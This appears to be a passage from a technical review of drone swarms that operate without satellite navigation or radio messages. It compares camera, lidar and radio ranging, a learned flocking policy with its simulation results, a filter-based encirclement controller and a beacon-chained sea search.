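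When distance readings between drones are missing, Lei and colleagues estimate them from the others. They can do this because two drones' positions relative to several others determine the distance between those two. The estimates add no new measurements and may be wrong if too many other readings are missing. The method also uses the drones' communication signals to measure distance, so they need no separate device for it, but jamming that blocks messages would block the distance measurements too.

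A single camera can estimate distance from how large a neighbouring drone looks. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a drone 25 centimetres wide spans 15 pixels at 10 metres and only 3 at 50 metres. A one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 0.7 metres at 10 metres and by 12 metres or more at 50 metres. A drone also needs several cameras to see in all directions, which adds weight and computing.

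Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but a small drone returns few laser points, and the number falls with the square of the distance. Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect their drones beyond about 10 metres. They covered each drone in strips of reflective tape, but the tape was hard to detect when the laser hit it at an angle of more than about 45 degrees. The sensor's field of view also extends only 7 degrees below the horizontal, so a neighbour 5 metres away leaves it after dropping about 0.6 metres.

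In tests, the system detected neighbours within the sensor's field of view 100 per cent of the time, and 99.2 per cent of its detections were real drones. These figures exclude neighbours above or below the field of view.

### Followers that exchange no messages

Choi and colleagues trained the followers with PPO in 512 parallel simulations, for 500 million steps in total. Each simulation contained a leader and four followers among randomly placed pillars. The leader headed for a goal 30 metres away. The followers were not given this goal and could not identify the leader.

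A follower's policy receives its own velocity and orientation, the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours, and a coarse lidar image of nearby obstacles. It returns a desired velocity. The reward penalises a follower for coming within 1.6 metres of another drone or straying more than 2 metres from the centre of the group. Unlike many flocking rules, it does not encourage followers to match their neighbours' velocities. When the leader turns, most of a follower's neighbours are still flying in the old direction, so matching their average could make the group lose the leader.

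The simulator added independent Gaussian noise of 2 centimetres to neighbours' positions. It also modelled hidden neighbours, the sensor's limited view and delays of up to 0.2 seconds. Independent noise is more reasonable for these positions than for odometry, because a lidar measurement of a neighbour does not accumulate error along the route.

The table shows the share of 100 simulated trials in which all five drones reached the goal without a collision.

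| Controller | No obstacles | Pillars, gaps of at least 10 m | Pillars, gaps of at least 5 m | Simple forest | Detailed forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| PACNav | 100% | 96% | 82% | 38% | 31% |
| Visual projection field | 100% | 80% | 27% | 6% | 5% |
| Modified flocking rules | 100% | 93% | 69% | 34% | 22% |

The three hand-written controllers used the same simulated lidar. The researchers had tuned them for open space, while the learned policy had trained among pillars, so some of its advantage there is unsurprising. However, its lead was largest in the two forests, neither of which was in its training.

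The success rate among the pillars with 5-metre gaps fell from 97 to 46 per cent when the group had ten followers instead of four. The drones stayed at similar heights to keep one another in view, so the group spread sideways to about 4.6 metres and barely fitted through the gaps.

The researchers then flew five real drones, each 25 centimetres across, in two indoor and three outdoor settings, including a stand of short trees. All the computing ran on board. There were no collisions, but the researchers report only one trial in each setting. With five successes in five trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The drones also flew in looser groups than in simulation, with an average radius of 2.3 to 2.9 metres compared with about 1.5.

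The followers depend only on what they can sense nearby, so neither GNSS interference nor jammed radio links can disrupt their spacing. But the group has to stay within about 10 metres and cannot share a warning or a new plan. It also depends on one leader. If odometry errors put the leader 50 metres off its route, the followers will stay in formation and follow it off course.

### Encirclement with filters and hand-written rules

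*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that also works without satellites or messages but doesn't use a learned policy. The drones circle a moving ground vehicle and can move to surround an approaching drone. Each drone keeps its own coordinate frame and uses Kalman filters to estimate the target's motion and the angles between itself and the drones ahead of and behind it on the circle. The angle between two directions is the same in any frame, so a heading disagreement between drones doesn't affect it.

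A formula adjusts each drone's turning rate:

ω = ω₀ + k(1/φ₁ + 1/φ₂)

Here ω₀ is the desired rate, k sets the strength of the correction, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the angles to the two neighbours, one positive and one negative. When the gaps are equal, the two fractions cancel. If a drone gets too close to one neighbour, that neighbour's fraction grows and changes the drone's speed round the circle to open the gap. An engineer can see from the formula what an error in either angle will do, which isn't possible with a neural network.

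In one flight, three small drones circled a vehicle with gaps of 60 to 180 degrees between them, compared with an ideal of 120, and stayed at least 0.5 metres apart. The paper's average gaps of 121.8, 126.5 and 145.5 degrees are unreliable, because they add up to 393.8 degrees and three gaps around a circle must add up to 360. The estimated angles were sometimes wrong by more than 20 degrees, mainly because the filter assumes that all the drones circle at the same rate, whereas each drone sets its rate from its own estimate of the vehicle's speed.

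The system gives up the ability to learn to handle obstacles or poor visibility, and the experiment tested neither. The drones were too small to carry the sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room supplied their relative positions, with Gaussian noise added. The researchers assumed that every drone could always see the others in all directions. The flights therefore show that the control method works on real drones when the measurements are available, whereas the lidar swarm also had to make the measurements itself.

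### A sea search that depends on messages

Yang and colleagues' method requires communication, but it supports a much larger formation and ties its position to the coast. Three beacon drones hover near the shore and find their positions from coastal features. Fourteen others search the sea, each locating itself by its distances to the beacons and to drones closer to the coast. Errors can build up along this chain, and two drones' errors may come from the same earlier measurement. The position filter accounts for this, because otherwise it could count one measurement twice and underestimate the uncertainty.

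In simulation, the drones searched a square 3 kilometres across in 221.1 seconds, with a typical position error of 0.45 metres. They stayed at least 40 metres apart, and the distances to their reference drones stayed just below the 850-metre limit. A smaller team of ten covered only 57.5 per cent of the area in 700 seconds because its chains were too short to reach the far side.

The researchers also prove that the drones will stay a safe distance apart between control steps, provided that their position errors stay within the calculated margins, each drone can find a command that satisfies all its limits, and all the commands take effect at the same time. Gaussian errors stay within the margin at least 98.9 per cent of the time. For other distributions, the guaranteed minimum is about 89 per cent.

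Each drone has to receive the others' positions, uncertainties and planned velocities ten times a second. Jamming the data link could therefore disrupt the search even though the drones don't use satellite navigation. The paper reports that simulated quadrotors still completed the mission despite wind, drifting beacons and communication faults, but the system has not flown outdoors. It also assumes open water and a fixed altitude, so it cannot steer around buildings or trees. A position error shared by all the beacons would move the whole search to the wrong area.
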